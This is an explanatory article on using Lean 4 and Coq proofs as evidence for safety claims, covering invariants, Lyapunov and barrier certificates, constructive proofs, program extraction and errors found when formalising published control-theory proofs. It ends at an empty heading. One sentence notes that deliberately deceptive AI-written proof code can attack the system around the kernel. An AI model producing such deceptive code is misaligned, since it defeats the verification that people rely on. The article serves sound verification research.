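# Machine-checked proofs in Lean 4 and Coq as evidence for safety claims

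## Safety claims, proofs and proof assistants

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written as code, in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The programs that do the checking, such as Lean 4 and Coq, are called proof assistants. Coq's developers have renamed it Rocq, a change completed in March 2025 according to the release notes of the Rocq Prover (2025). Mathematicians used Coq to check the proof of the four colour theorem, and it also underlies CompCert, a verified compiler for C, according to the Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents*. Control engineers and AI safety researchers have also used these tools to support safety claims. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asks for verified AI in its CLARA programme, but by "verified" it does not mean proved as a theorem in Lean or Coq.

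A safety claim is a statement that a given system, under stated conditions, never does a given harmful thing. For example, it might state that a lift never moves with its doors open, or that a program never gets out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which its developers run it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that one bad run refutes such a claim, but no finite list of good runs establishes it. Suppose the claim is that a quantity never passes 2, but the quantity starts at 1 and a faulty controller multiplies it by 1.0001 at every step. A test of 5,000 steps finds nothing wrong because the quantity doesn't pass 2 until step 6,932.

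A theorem can cover all the runs at once. An engineer models the system mathematically, defines which of the model's states are harmful, and proves that no run the model allows reaches one. The proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that no harmful state has. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or step, so a finite argument can settle it. Induction on the number of steps then shows that runs of any length avoid the harmful states.

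Turing's undecidability theorem of 1936 rules out a single procedure that would sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. Some safe programs have no such proof in a given formal theory. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system containing an AI agent so that the proof exists before deployment, rather than look for one afterwards.

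Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed much the same scheme for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof certificate that others can audit. They accept both theorems and upper bounds on the probability of harm as guarantees. They also acknowledge that "harm" and "causing harm" are hard to define formally, so for an AI operating in the real world, even formulating the statement to prove is an open problem.

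A theorem is usually only part of the evidence for a safety claim. Aviation and nuclear engineers customarily present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. It lists seven families of evidence for AI systems, including formal methods, test results, expert judgement and data from operation.

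### Dynamical systems and certificates

Safety claims in control engineering are about dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes, either in steps, $x_{k+1} = F(x_k)$, or continuously, $\dot{x} = f(x)$. For a vehicle, the state might include position and speed. Engineers cannot compute a run from each of infinitely many starting states, so they look for a certificate, a function of the state whose values prove the safety claim without computing any runs.

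A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It is continuous, equals zero at a resting point of the system, is positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a function exists, the resting point is stable. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, give the textbook definition of "stable": for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a run starting within $\delta$ of the point stays within $\varepsilon$ of it for all later time.

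A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires it to be at least zero on every initial state and negative on every unsafe state. A further condition keeps runs from crossing from nonnegative to negative values. In continuous time, under the usual smoothness assumptions, it is enough that the function is increasing along the run wherever its value is zero, so that a run reaching the boundary turns back.

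### One claim proved in prose

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce Lean to control engineers with an example small enough to follow in full. The system has a single number as its state, perhaps the deviation of a temperature from its target, and the rule is

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k .$$

The claim is that if $|a| \le 1$, then every interval $[-r, r]$ is invariant, meaning that a run that starts in the interval stays in it.

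The proof goes by induction. At step 0 the state lies in the interval by assumption, so $|x_0| \le r$. Suppose that $|x_k| \le r$ at some step $k$. Then

$$|x_{k+1}| = |a\,x_k| = |a|\,|x_k| \le |x_k| \le r ,$$

so the bound also holds at step $k+1$. Since it holds at step 0 and passes from each step to the next, it holds at every step.

In the example, the function $V(x) = |x|$ never increases along a run, so it is a Lyapunov function for the resting point 0. If the unsafe states are those outside the interval, $B(x) = r - |x|$ is a barrier certificate, because it is nonnegative inside the interval and negative outside, and no step takes it from nonnegative to negative.

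To accept the prose proof, a reader has to agree that the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, that multiplying a non-negative number by something no greater than 1 cannot enlarge it, and that induction covers every $k$. Checking these steps takes a minute. Published proofs in control theory can run to pages of matrix inequalities, probabilistic arguments and limits, and their authors often condense the delicate steps for lack of space or by oversight. Refereeing such proofs line by line is hard, and Mejari and colleagues note that proofs with gaps and errors are still published. In practice, most readers of a long proof therefore trust the author and the referees.

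### How Lean and Coq check a proof

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and many compilers reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean and Coq apply the same discipline to logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression in the language) of that type. In Lean, `ρ : ℝ` means that ρ is a real number, and `h : ρ < 1` means that h is a proof that ρ is less than 1. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "P(k) for every k" is a function that takes any k and returns a proof of P(k). This is called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and it lets Lean and Coq check a proof mechanically by checking that a term has its stated type.

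The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks proofs, and an author's proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it. Large proof terms are tedious to write by hand, so authors mostly use tactics, which build the terms for them. A tactic is a command that acts on the current goal, the statement still to prove, and either proves it or replaces it with simpler goals. Some tactics automate much of this work. For example, Lean's `linarith` finds proofs of linear inequalities from the available assumptions.

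Tactics are ordinary programs and may have bugs, but at worst a faulty tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects. The Rocq Prover manual links this separation of tactics from the kernel to the de Bruijn criterion, the principle of keeping the code that users must trust small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes. The separation also means that, in principle, it doesn't matter where a proof comes from, so an AI model can write one without anybody having to trust the model. In practice, Lean's developers recommend a stricter checking procedure for AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed, because deliberately deceptive code can attack the parts of the system around the kernel.

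Proof authors usually build on existing theorems. Mathlib, the shared library for Lean 4, held over 270,000 theorems by more than 750 contributors in June 2026, according to Lean's developers. An author can invoke one by name, much as a paper cites a textbook. Doll and Shames, defending their own choice of tool, say they chose Lean for their control library partly because Coq's mathematics of limits and derivatives, which control theory needs, is split among competing libraries.

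Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. It closes any goal, and Lean gives a warning at the theorem that uses it. The gap is easier to miss in a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still puts its usual double check mark beside the later theorem, because the mark covers only the step from the earlier results to the new one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom, or statement assumed without proof, on which a theorem depends directly or indirectly. If any proof it depends on is missing, the list includes `sorryAx`. The corresponding command in Coq's *Vernacular commands* is `Print Assumptions`, which prints "Closed under the global context" for a theorem that assumes nothing.

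A finished Lean theorem normally depends on at most three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation links two objects, they become equal in the quotient, the type that Lean forms by merging linked objects.
- `Classical.choice`: given any type known to have a member, Lean may pick one. This lets an author prove that something exists without showing how to produce it, which a constructive proof would have to do.

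Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation, because Lean lets an author declare any axiom and cannot check whether it is consistent with the rest. *Axioms*, in The Lean Language Reference, gives an example that takes a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

### The same claim in Lean

The code below adapts the interval proof of Mejari and colleagues, with some names changed and the chain of inequalities slightly rearranged.

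```lean
import Mathlib

-- a single step cannot leave the interval
theorem one_step (a r s : ℝ) (small : |a| ≤ 1) (inside : |s| ≤ r) :
    |a * s| ≤ r := by
  calc |a * s| = |a| * |s| := abs_mul a s
    _ ≤ 1 * |s| := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right small (abs_nonneg s)
    _ = |s| := one_mul |s|
    _ ≤ r := inside

-- the model
def traj (a x₀ : ℝ) : ℕ → ℝ
  | 0 => x₀
  | k + 1 => a * traj a x₀ k

-- the safety claim
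theorem stays_inside (a x₀ r : ℝ) (ha : |a| ≤ 1) (h0 : |x₀| ≤ r) :
    ∀ k, |traj a x₀ k| ≤ r := by
  intro k
  induction k with
  | zero => rw [traj]; exact h0
  | succ k ih => rw [traj]; exact one_step a r (traj a x₀ k) ha ih
```

In each theorem, the brackets after the name hold the objects and assumptions, the conclusion follows the colon outside them, and `:= by` opens the proof. In `one_step`, the `calc` block is the chain of inequalities from the prose proof, with `s` for the current state and a reason for each link. For example, `abs_mul` is the Mathlib theorem that $|a s| = |a||s|$. The definition `traj` is the model, giving the state at step 0 and the rule for every later step. In `stays_inside`, the tactic `induction` splits the goal into the case of step 0, which is the assumption `h0`, and the step from $k$ to $k+1$, for which Lean supplies `ih`, a proof that the bound holds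 at $k$. In both cases, `rw [traj]` first replaces `traj` by its definition. The last line passes `ih` to `one_step`, which acts as a function and returns the proof for $k+1$.

A reader who wants to rely on this result can skip the proofs, but has to read the definition of `traj` and the statement of `stays_inside`, and has to trust that Mathlib's real numbers, absolute value and ≤ are the familiar ones. The statement takes a little interpretation, because it never uses the word "invariant" and instead expresses the idea through `∀ k` and the free choice of `x₀` and `r`. It also does not require `r` to be positive. If `r` is negative, no starting point satisfies `h0` and the theorem is vacuously true, which does no harm here.

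To accept that the proof is correct, the reader has to trust the kernel, the logic it implements and the listed axioms, rather than the author and referees. Mejari and colleagues ran `#print axioms` on all their theorems and found only the three standard axioms. This trusted base does not grow with the length of the proof, so the advantage over prose is slight for a five-line argument and considerable for a fifty-page one. In both versions, the reader still has to believe that $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k$ describes the actual device.

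### What acceptance by the kernel leaves open

Kang and Kim list four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the system. The proof itself establishes none of these conditions. The first two both concern the checker, so the four conditions can be treated as three questions, about the checker, the definitions, and the model.

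One question is whether the proof checker is correct. The kernel, the program that checks proofs, can itself contain errors, and Lean's developers fixed several in theirs in 2026.

Another question is whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what its authors and readers think it does. If somebody had typed `|a| ≤ -1` instead of `|a| ≤ 1`, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that theorem too, because no number satisfies the assumption and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Doll and Shames similarly warn that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable.

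The remaining question is whether the model fits the system. Suppose $a = 1$ and the real device also receives a steady push of 0.01 at every step, which the equation leaves out. The state then eventually drifts out of every interval, although `stays_inside` is still true. Kang and Kim think this question distinguishes security from mathematics. Mathematicians can treat a sound checker, a consistent theory and adequate definitions as shared background, but an attacker tests whether the model fits the deployed system by attacking that system.

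## Constructive proofs and machine-checked proofs

The textbook definition of stability requires that a suitable δ exist for every ε. A classical proof, the ordinary kind in mathematics, can establish this without giving a value of δ, because it only has to show that a δ cannot fail to exist. *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda* (Brough, 2026) explains that a constructive proof has to provide a method for getting δ from ε. The object that a constructive proof produces, here δ or the method for computing it, is called the witness.

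A proof can be constructive without being machine-checked, or the reverse. The first property depends on what the proof provides, and the second on who or what verified its steps. People often confuse the two, partly because many proof assistants grew out of constructive logic.

### An example of each combination

Most published control theory uses classical logic and is written in prose. For example, authors commonly prove that an optimal control exists by taking a sequence of better and better controls and extracting a convergent subsequence. Osinenko (2025), in *Towards a constructive framework for control theory*, objects that this argument doesn't show how to extract the subsequence. An engineer learns that the optimal control exists, but not how to compute it.

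Osinenko's replacement is constructive but still written in prose. It applies to controls that share a bound on their size and a bound on how fast they vary, on the grounds that physical signals have both. Given a tolerance ε, the proof builds a finite list of piecewise linear controls and picks one whose cost is within ε of the best possible. An engineer can compute this control, though it may not be exactly optimal.

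A machine-checked proof can use classical logic. In 2018 Damien Rouhling used Coq to check a proof that a control function for an inverted pendulum works. *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates* (Devadze, Magron and Streif, 2020) reports that the proof uses classical logic and that Rouhling acknowledged the development could not produce a runnable program.

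CompCert, the verified C compiler, is both machine-checked and constructive, with the compiler itself as the witness. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes how its developers wrote the verified parts as programs in Coq, proved them correct there, and had Coq translate them into executable code.

### A stability proof that gives δ

Suppose a system has the Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with smallest eigenvalue 1 and largest eigenvalue 4. The eigenvalues bound $V$ from both sides:

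$$|x|^2 \le V(x) \le 4|x|^2 .$$

Now take any $\varepsilon > 0$ and a run that starts with $|x(0)| < \varepsilon/2$. Since $V$ never increases along the run, at every later time

$$|x(t)|^2 \le V(x(t)) \le V(x(0)) \le 4|x(0)|^2 < \varepsilon^2 .$$

So $\delta = \varepsilon/2$ works. For example, starting with a deviation under 5 cm keeps it under 10 cm. With other eigenvalues, the same argument gives $\delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$.

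The eigenvalues alone cannot give a better bound. The system $\dot x_1 = 4x_2,\ \dot x_2 = -x_1$ keeps $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ constant, and its trajectory from $(0, c)$ later passes through $(2c, 0)$, which is twice as far from the origin.

The general Lyapunov theorem also covers non-quadratic functions, so there may be no eigenvalues to use. The proof needs a single positive number that $V$ exceeds at every point at distance ε or more, and the fact that $V$ is positive at each point does not provide one. The Lean kernel has checked Doll and Shames's proof of the theorem, but the proof uses contradiction and compactness, so it does not give a value for δ.

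The difficulty isn't specific to their proof. In one school of constructive mathematics, a uniformly continuous function on $[0,1]$ can be positive at every point and still have infimum 0, according to *(Seemingly) Impossible Theorems in Constructive Mathematics* (2019). A constructive Lyapunov theorem must therefore assume more about $V$. The version Osinenko describes requires lower and upper bounds on $V$ that grow with distance in a quantified way, like the earlier bounds $|x|^2$ and $4|x|^2$. The region of safe starting points then depends only on the given functions.

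Lean users can still have a witness if they put it in the statement. Compare

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists \delta > 0\ \forall x(0):\ |x(0)| < \delta \Rightarrow \forall t \ge 0\ |x(t)| < \varepsilon$$

with

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \forall x(0):\ |x(0)| < \varepsilon/2 \Rightarrow \forall t \ge 0\ |x(t)| < \varepsilon .$$

Anyone who reads the version with ε/2 has the bound, whatever logic the proof uses.

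### Excluded middle and choice

The law of the excluded middle holds that for every statement P, either P or not-P is true. Constructive logic does not assume this law. According to Murray (2022), in *Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant*, a constructive proof of "P or Q" must identify which of the two holds and prove it, and a constructive proof of "there is an x with property P" must give a particular x and a proof that it has the property.

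Excluded middle lets a proof use "P or not-P" without establishing which one holds. For example, a program that can only compute better and better approximations to a real number cannot in general decide whether the number is zero, since a nonzero digit may still appear after a thousand zeros. Excluded middle also allows the step from "it is impossible that no δ works" to "some δ works", so a proof by contradiction can show that a suitable δ exists without providing one.

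The axiom of choice says that if every x has a suitable y, then some function picks a suitable y for every x. Diaconescu's theorem shows that this axiom implies excluded middle. Lean's library proves excluded middle from `Classical.choice` this way, and the everyday tactic `by_cases`, which splits a proof into the cases "P" and "not P", relies on excluded middle. The course note *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) points out that Mathlib also uses classical logic freely.

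Coq is constructive by default, so an author who wants classical logic has to add it. Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Logic.Diaconescu* derives excluded middle from versions of the axiom of choice, but only by assuming choice. Many authors do add classical assumptions. According to Osinenko, Cohen and Rouhling's Coq proof of LaSalle's principle, a theorem about the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, used a classical axiomatisation of the real numbers, though they thought the results were close to constructive. A proof in Coq is therefore not necessarily constructive.

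The list of axioms a Lean definition depends on doesn't always show whether the definition can be run. Lean's reference manual defines a function `nextOdd` that returns a number together with a proof that it is odd and equals either the input or the input plus one. The axiom list for `nextOdd` includes `Classical.choice`, yet the program runs and returns 5 for both 4 and 5. The axiom occurs only in the proof, which the compiler can ignore. If a definition uses choice to produce the data itself, Lean requires it to be marked `noncomputable`.

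Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* explains that Lean discards the details of how a theorem was proved, so an ordinary existence theorem keeps no witness for programs to use, even if its author constructed one. An author who wants a usable δ has to define it as a function and prove that it works, or return the value and the proof together, as `nextOdd` does.

### Extracting programs from proofs

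A constructive proof that every input has a suitable output contains a procedure for finding that output. Program extraction turns this procedure into ordinary code. Coq's extractor removes the parts of the proof that don't affect the result and translates the rest into OCaml, Haskell or Scheme. Paulin-Mohring proposed the approach for Coq's logic in 1989, and Letouzey later removed several restrictions, according to *QED at Large* (2020).

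Extraction adds to the trusted base. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) notes that CompCert's users have to trust the extractor and OCaml as well as the kernel. Coq's types are richer than OCaml's, so the extractor sometimes has to insert a command that switches off OCaml's type checking locally. An error there could in theory produce a program that differs from the one in Coq. *A formally verified compiler back-end* reported in 2009 that CompCert never needed this command, but the 2022 paper gives an example that does need it and is similar to code in one of CompCert's modules.

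Researchers have also verified extraction itself. The pipeline in *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) covered several smaller languages but not yet OCaml. OCaml and Haskell are unsuitable for controllers whose code runs directly on hardware without an operating system, because both languages use garbage collection. *Pleasant Imperative Program Proofs with GallinaC* (2025) therefore describes a route from Coq through CompCert instead.

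### Lyapunov stability in Minlog

Devadze and colleagues combined constructive analysis with machine checking to verify Lyapunov functions. They used Minlog, a proof assistant designed to extract programs from proofs. Minlog can also generate a proof that each extracted program is correct.

Their method applies to systems $\dot{x} = f(x)$ where $f$ is polynomial with rational coefficients. It looks for a polynomial Lyapunov function $V$, so neither $V$ nor its rate of decrease, $-\nabla V \cdot f$, may ever be negative. Checking directly that a polynomial is never negative is hard, so the method looks for a $V$ that makes both polynomials sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid Lyapunov function.

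A numerical optimiser does the search, but its answer satisfies the required equations only approximately because of rounding. A program called RealCertify corrects this by setting aside a small positive part of the polynomial, finding an approximate sum of squares for the remainder, and using the reserved part to absorb the rounding errors. The result is an exact identity with rational coefficients, which Minlog then checks, so nobody has to trust the optimiser or RealCertify.

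One of their three examples is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1^3 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2 .$$

The search finds $V = 1.115\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. The terms in $x_1x_2$ cancel in the derivative, so $V$ decreases at a rate of $2.23\,(x_1^4 + x_2^2)$. This rate is positive everywhere except at the origin, so runs that start near the origin stay close to it and converge to it.

The constructive part is a witness η for the positivity of $V$. If a point is at least $2^{-p}$ from the origin, then $V$ exceeds $2^{-\eta(p)}$ there. For $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the proof finds a coordinate of size at least $2^{-k}$, whose square contributes at least $2^{-2k}$ to $V$. Minlog extracts η from this proof as a short program.

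This η is the positive lower bound that was missing from the general theorem. For $\varepsilon = 2^{-p}$, δ must be small enough that $V$ is below $2^{-\eta(p)}$ at every point within δ. The continuity data that Minlog stores with each function give such a δ. A run starting within δ can never reach distance $2^{-p}$, because $V$ would have to increase.

For the other two examples, a system with three variables and one that moves in discrete steps, the method establishes stability but not convergence. Devadze and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say that larger systems run into the usual scaling problems of sum-of-squares methods. Minlog checks the conditions on $V$, but for the theorem that these conditions imply stability, the paper cites a textbook and describes no formal proof, so the phrase "formally proved stable" overstates what Minlog checks.

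### When an engineer needs the witness, the check or both

A claim that something never happens, such as `stays_inside` in the previous section, does not assert that anything exists, so there is no witness to ask for. If the proof is long, checking it by machine is more useful than making it constructive.

Engineers need the witness when they will use it, for example as a limit on the starting state, a sampling period or a control law. In a study of a traction controller, Osinenko and colleagues used constructive analysis to compute how often the controller had to sample, and obtained a practically usable bound of 1 millisecond. Relying on an object that exists only in theory can do harm. Osinenko cites 2019 work by Sutherland and colleagues in which a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem lost stability because the optimal control was not unique and the computation was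 inexact. In *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control*, Osinenko (2026) accepts that the gap between exact theory and approximate computation is harmless in some routine work, but argues that it becomes apparent in safety-critical and certified systems.

A witness can be impractical to compute. Murray found that computing some witnesses in the Agda library could take days. A bound can also be correct but too conservative to use.

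A prose proof is enough for a witness as simple as $\delta = \varepsilon/2$, because any engineer can check it in a minute. A proof that is both constructive and machine-checked becomes valuable when the witness is too complicated to check by hand and people will depend on it directly, as with a compiler or a controller extracted from the proof.

### What constructive prose can still omit

A constructive proof describes a procedure, but it can still leave out much of the detail a formal proof needs. *Computer-assisted proofs in LEAN4* (Nijholt, 2025) gives the example of a two-line proof that the square of an even number is even: if $n = 2k$, then $n^2 = 2(2k^2)$. To check this proof, a computer also needs a definition of a square and justifications for reordering the factors and for treating $2k^2$ as an integer.

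Constructive authors also leave out witnesses. Osinenko defines a real number by an operation that computes rational approximations to it, then stops mentioning these operations for brevity. In Brough's Agda code, nearly every tolerance comes with an explicit proof that it is positive, but the accompanying prose usually omits these proofs.

Hypotheses can be missing too. Brough formalised a constructive account of the real numbers from a textbook on homotopy type theory. The book remarks that identities in several variables carry over from the rationals to the reals in the same way as identities in one variable. It doesn't specify whether the functions have to be continuous in all variables jointly or only in each one separately. Brough had to work out that separate continuity is enough, and prove a new lemma. Elsewhere, the book's notation left a piece of data implicit, and Brough's first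 translation dropped it. The omission was found only after more than two thousand lines of code had been written.

A constructive proof can also be wrong. Osinenko's 2025 paper includes a constructive version of Danskin's theorem, a result used to make neural networks robust to adversarial inputs. Let $\psi(x)$ be the maximum of $\varphi(x, \theta)$ over $\theta$. According to the printed theorem, for every $\delta > 0$, the slope of $\psi$ equals the largest slope of $\varphi$ among all $\theta$ for which $\varphi(x, \theta)$ is within $\delta$ of the maximum.

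A small example refutes this. Let $\varphi(x, \theta) = \theta x$ with θ between 0 and 1. Near $x = -1$ the maximum is always 0, reached at $\theta = 0$, so the slope of ψ is 0. But at $x = -1$ every θ up to δ gives a value within δ of the maximum, and the largest slope among them is δ (for δ up to 1). The last part of the proof contains an error that both Lean and Coq would reject. It takes a θ that meets a stricter tolerance, $\varepsilon\delta$ with $\varepsilon < 1$, and treats it as an arbitrary θ that meets the tolerance δ.

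## What formalising a prose proof brings to light

Formalising a published proof means filling in every step that its author skipped. Most of these steps are routine, but occasionally one doesn't follow, or the theorem turns out to have two possible meanings. Researchers ran into such problems with a textbook lemma about noise, a controller for an inverted pendulum, and an algorithm that lets a network of robots agree on a number. All three conclusions held, although the lemma needed a qualification.

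### A textbook lemma about noise

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds models from measured data, and Lennart Ljung's *System Identification* (second edition, 1999) is a standard textbook on it. Ljung models the disturbance in a measurement as filtered white noise:

$$v(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} h(k)\,e(t-k).$$

Here the $e(t)$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance λ, and the $h(k)$ are fixed weights whose absolute values have a finite sum. Lemma 3.1 in the book gives a formula for recovering the noise $e$ from the disturbance $v$. Let $H(z) = \sum_k h(k) z^{-k}$, and suppose that $1/H(z)$ is analytic for $|z| \ge 1$, with the expansion $\sum_k \tilde h(k) z^{-k}$. Then, according to the lemma, $e(t) = \sum_k \tilde h(k)\,v(t-k)$.

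The proof substitutes the definition of $v$ into this formula, which gives the double sum

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\,\sum_{j\ge 0} \tilde h(k)\,h(j)\,e(t-k-j).$$

It then regroups the terms by their total delay, $k+j$. Since $H$ times $1/H$ is 1, the weights add up to 1 at total delay zero and to 0 at every other total delay, which leaves only $e(t)$.

Regrouping an infinite sum can change its value, unlike regrouping a finite one. The textbook proof regroups an infinite sum without justification, and Mejari and colleagues had to justify the step before it would check in Lean.

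They also give an example in which the step fails. Let $v(t) = e(t) - \tfrac12 e(t-1)$, or $H(q) = 1 - \tfrac12 q^{-1}$ in the book's notation, where $q^{-1}$ is a delay of one step. The inverse weights are $\tilde h(k) = 2^{-k}$. Now take the sequence $e(t) = 2^{-t}$. Then

$$v(t) = 2^{-t} - \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-(t-1)} = 0$$

for every $t$, so the formula returns 0 instead of $e(t)$. At $t = 0$, each $k$ contributes a term $+1$ and a term $-1$ to the double sum. Added in the original order, they give $(1-1)+(1-1)+\dots = 0$. Grouped by total delay, they give $1+(-1+1)+(-1+1)+\dots = 1$.

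Mejari and colleagues point out that Lean did not find this counterexample. Lean rejects any proof step that lacks a justification, whether the step is false or merely unproved, and the authors have to work out which.

The regrouping is valid if $X_t$, the double sum with every term replaced by its absolute value, is finite. If the noise is bounded in absolute value by $M$, then $X_t \le M \sum_k|\tilde h(k)| \sum_j|h(j)|$, which is finite, and the lemma holds as Ljung stated it. White noise with finite variance $\lambda$ may be unbounded, but the average of $|e(t)|$ is at most $\sqrt\lambda$, so the average of $X_t$ is at most $\sqrt\lambda \sum_k|\tilde h(k)| \sum_j|h(j)|$. A nonnegative random quantity with a finite average is finite with probability one. The repaired lemma therefore holds with probability one, but not for every sequence the noise could produce. Its Lean proof fits in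 one file and, apart from this repair, follows the textbook.

The gap hardly matters in practice. The noise in the counterexample doubles with every step into the past, so it exceeds a million after 20 steps, and it must extend infinitely far back. If the noise starts at some point in time, only finitely many terms are nonzero and the regrouping is valid. Still, a safety claim that holds "for every disturbance" is stronger than one that holds "with probability one", and an engineer who wants the stronger claim has to assume bounded noise.

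### A controller for the inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a pole hinged to a cart, and the controller has to swing the pole upright by moving the cart. Lozano, Fantoni and Block published a control law for it in 2000, with a proof that it works. Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function for the Inverted Pendulum*, found several mistakes in that proof.

The proof relies on the function

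$$V = \tfrac{k_E}{2}E^2 + \tfrac{k_v}{2}\dot x^2 + \tfrac{k_x}{2}x^2,$$

where $x$ is the position of the cart, $E$ is the energy of the system, measured so that it is zero when everything is at rest with the pole upright, and the $k$'s are positive constants. Lozano and colleagues chose the force on the cart so that $V$ never increases. However, the formula for the force contains a fraction whose denominator is zero at certain energies, so $|E|$ has to stay below some limit $b$. Requiring $V < k_E b^2/2$ ensures this, because $V$ is at least $k_E E^2/2$.

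The original proof omits the factor $k_E$ from this condition, so the condition admits too many starting states whenever $k_E$ is below 1. This mistake would concern an engineer most, because the condition determines where the controller may be switched on.

Another mistake was a circular argument. To show that a run never leaves the permitted states, the original proof relied on $V$ never increasing. But calculating how $V$ changes requires the force to be well defined, and the proof that it is well defined relied on the run staying in the permitted states. Rouhling removed the circularity by requiring every run to start with $V$ strictly below the limit. If $V$ ever reached the limit, there would be a first time it did. The force would have been well defined until then, so $V$ could not have increased, which is a contradiction.

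Lozano and colleagues also repeatedly assumed that if a quantity is zero at some moment, its rate of change is zero then too. This is false for $\sin t$ at $t = 0$, where the rate of change is 1. Rouhling found a simpler argument that avoids the assumption. In the case at issue, the cosine of the pole's angle can take only finitely many values, and a continuous quantity with finitely many possible values must be constant.

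With these repairs the theorem holds. The formalisation added about 2,500 lines to an earlier Coq development, 1,000 of them about the pendulum. It still assumes, as an explicit hypothesis, that the equations of motion have unique solutions that depend continuously on the starting state. This is a standard theorem, but the only Coq proof of it that Rouhling knew of used a different library of real numbers.

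### Agreement in a network with malicious nodes

The W-MSR algorithm lets robots or other networked devices converge on a common value even if up to $F$ of them are malicious. At each step, a node collects its neighbours' values. It discards the $F$ largest of the values above its own, or all of those values if there are fewer than $F$, and does the same with the smallest values below its own. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining values.

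LeBlanc and colleagues published a proof in 2013 that this works exactly when the network is sufficiently robust. A network is sufficiently robust if, for every pair of non-overlapping groups of nodes, either every node in one of the groups receives values from at least $F+1$ nodes outside its group, or at least $F+1$ nodes across the two groups do.

In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) formalised the theorem in Coq for networks that don't change over time and malicious nodes that send the same value to all their neighbours. They found that the 2013 paper only outlined the argument for a key safety lemma, that a normal node's value never moves outside the current range of the normal nodes' values. The 2013 paper also sketched a proof that the algorithm can fail on a network that isn't robust, but it gave no concrete example,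 so Tekriwal and colleagues had to construct one, including the weights.

One definition was also incomplete. The paper calls a node malicious if, at some step, it departs from the weighted average it should have computed, but defines the weights only for normal nodes. Extending the weights to all nodes fixed this without restricting the malicious nodes, which can ignore the weights.

The main theorem itself was ambiguous. It could mean either of the following:

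- For each choice of malicious nodes, their behaviour and the starting values, the normal nodes reach agreement if and only if the network is robust.
- The normal nodes reach agreement for all such choices if and only if the network is robust.

The theorem is false under the first reading, because two honest robots that cannot communicate but both start at 5 will agree forever, even though their network isn't robust. Tekriwal and colleagues proved the theorem under the second reading. Their work took about 11,000 lines of Coq and six person-months.

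The paper also makes a mistake in explaining the Coq proof, where it describes both the highest and the lowest value among the normal nodes as decreasing over time. The lowest value never decreases, and the Coq statement is correct on this point.

### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases do not show that most prose proofs in control theory have gaps. Mejari and colleagues chose Ljung's lemma to illustrate what Lean can do, and a lemma with a subtle flaw makes a better illustration than one without. More generally, finding an error helps justify a formalisation, so authors have good reason to mention it in the abstract. A formalisation that found no errors is less likely to be written up, or to be cited in a discussion like this one.

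Other biases have the opposite effect and favour sound results. Tekriwal and colleagues picked W-MSR because it is widely used, and Rouhling picked a standard benchmark. Such results have had more readers than an average conference paper, and their proofs may well be better. People are also reluctant to spend six months formalising a theorem they suspect is false, so the fact that all three conclusions held is weak evidence that published theorems are usually true.

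To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to pick published theorems at random, try to formalise all of them, and report the failures too. They would also need to separate kinds of defect, since a proof left to the reader, as in the W-MSR paper, is less serious than a wrong constant in an operating condition. Some discoveries aren't defects. For example, when Doll and Shames formalised the small-gain theorem, a result about feedback loops, they found that they could drop an assumption.

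### Belief through reading and reuse

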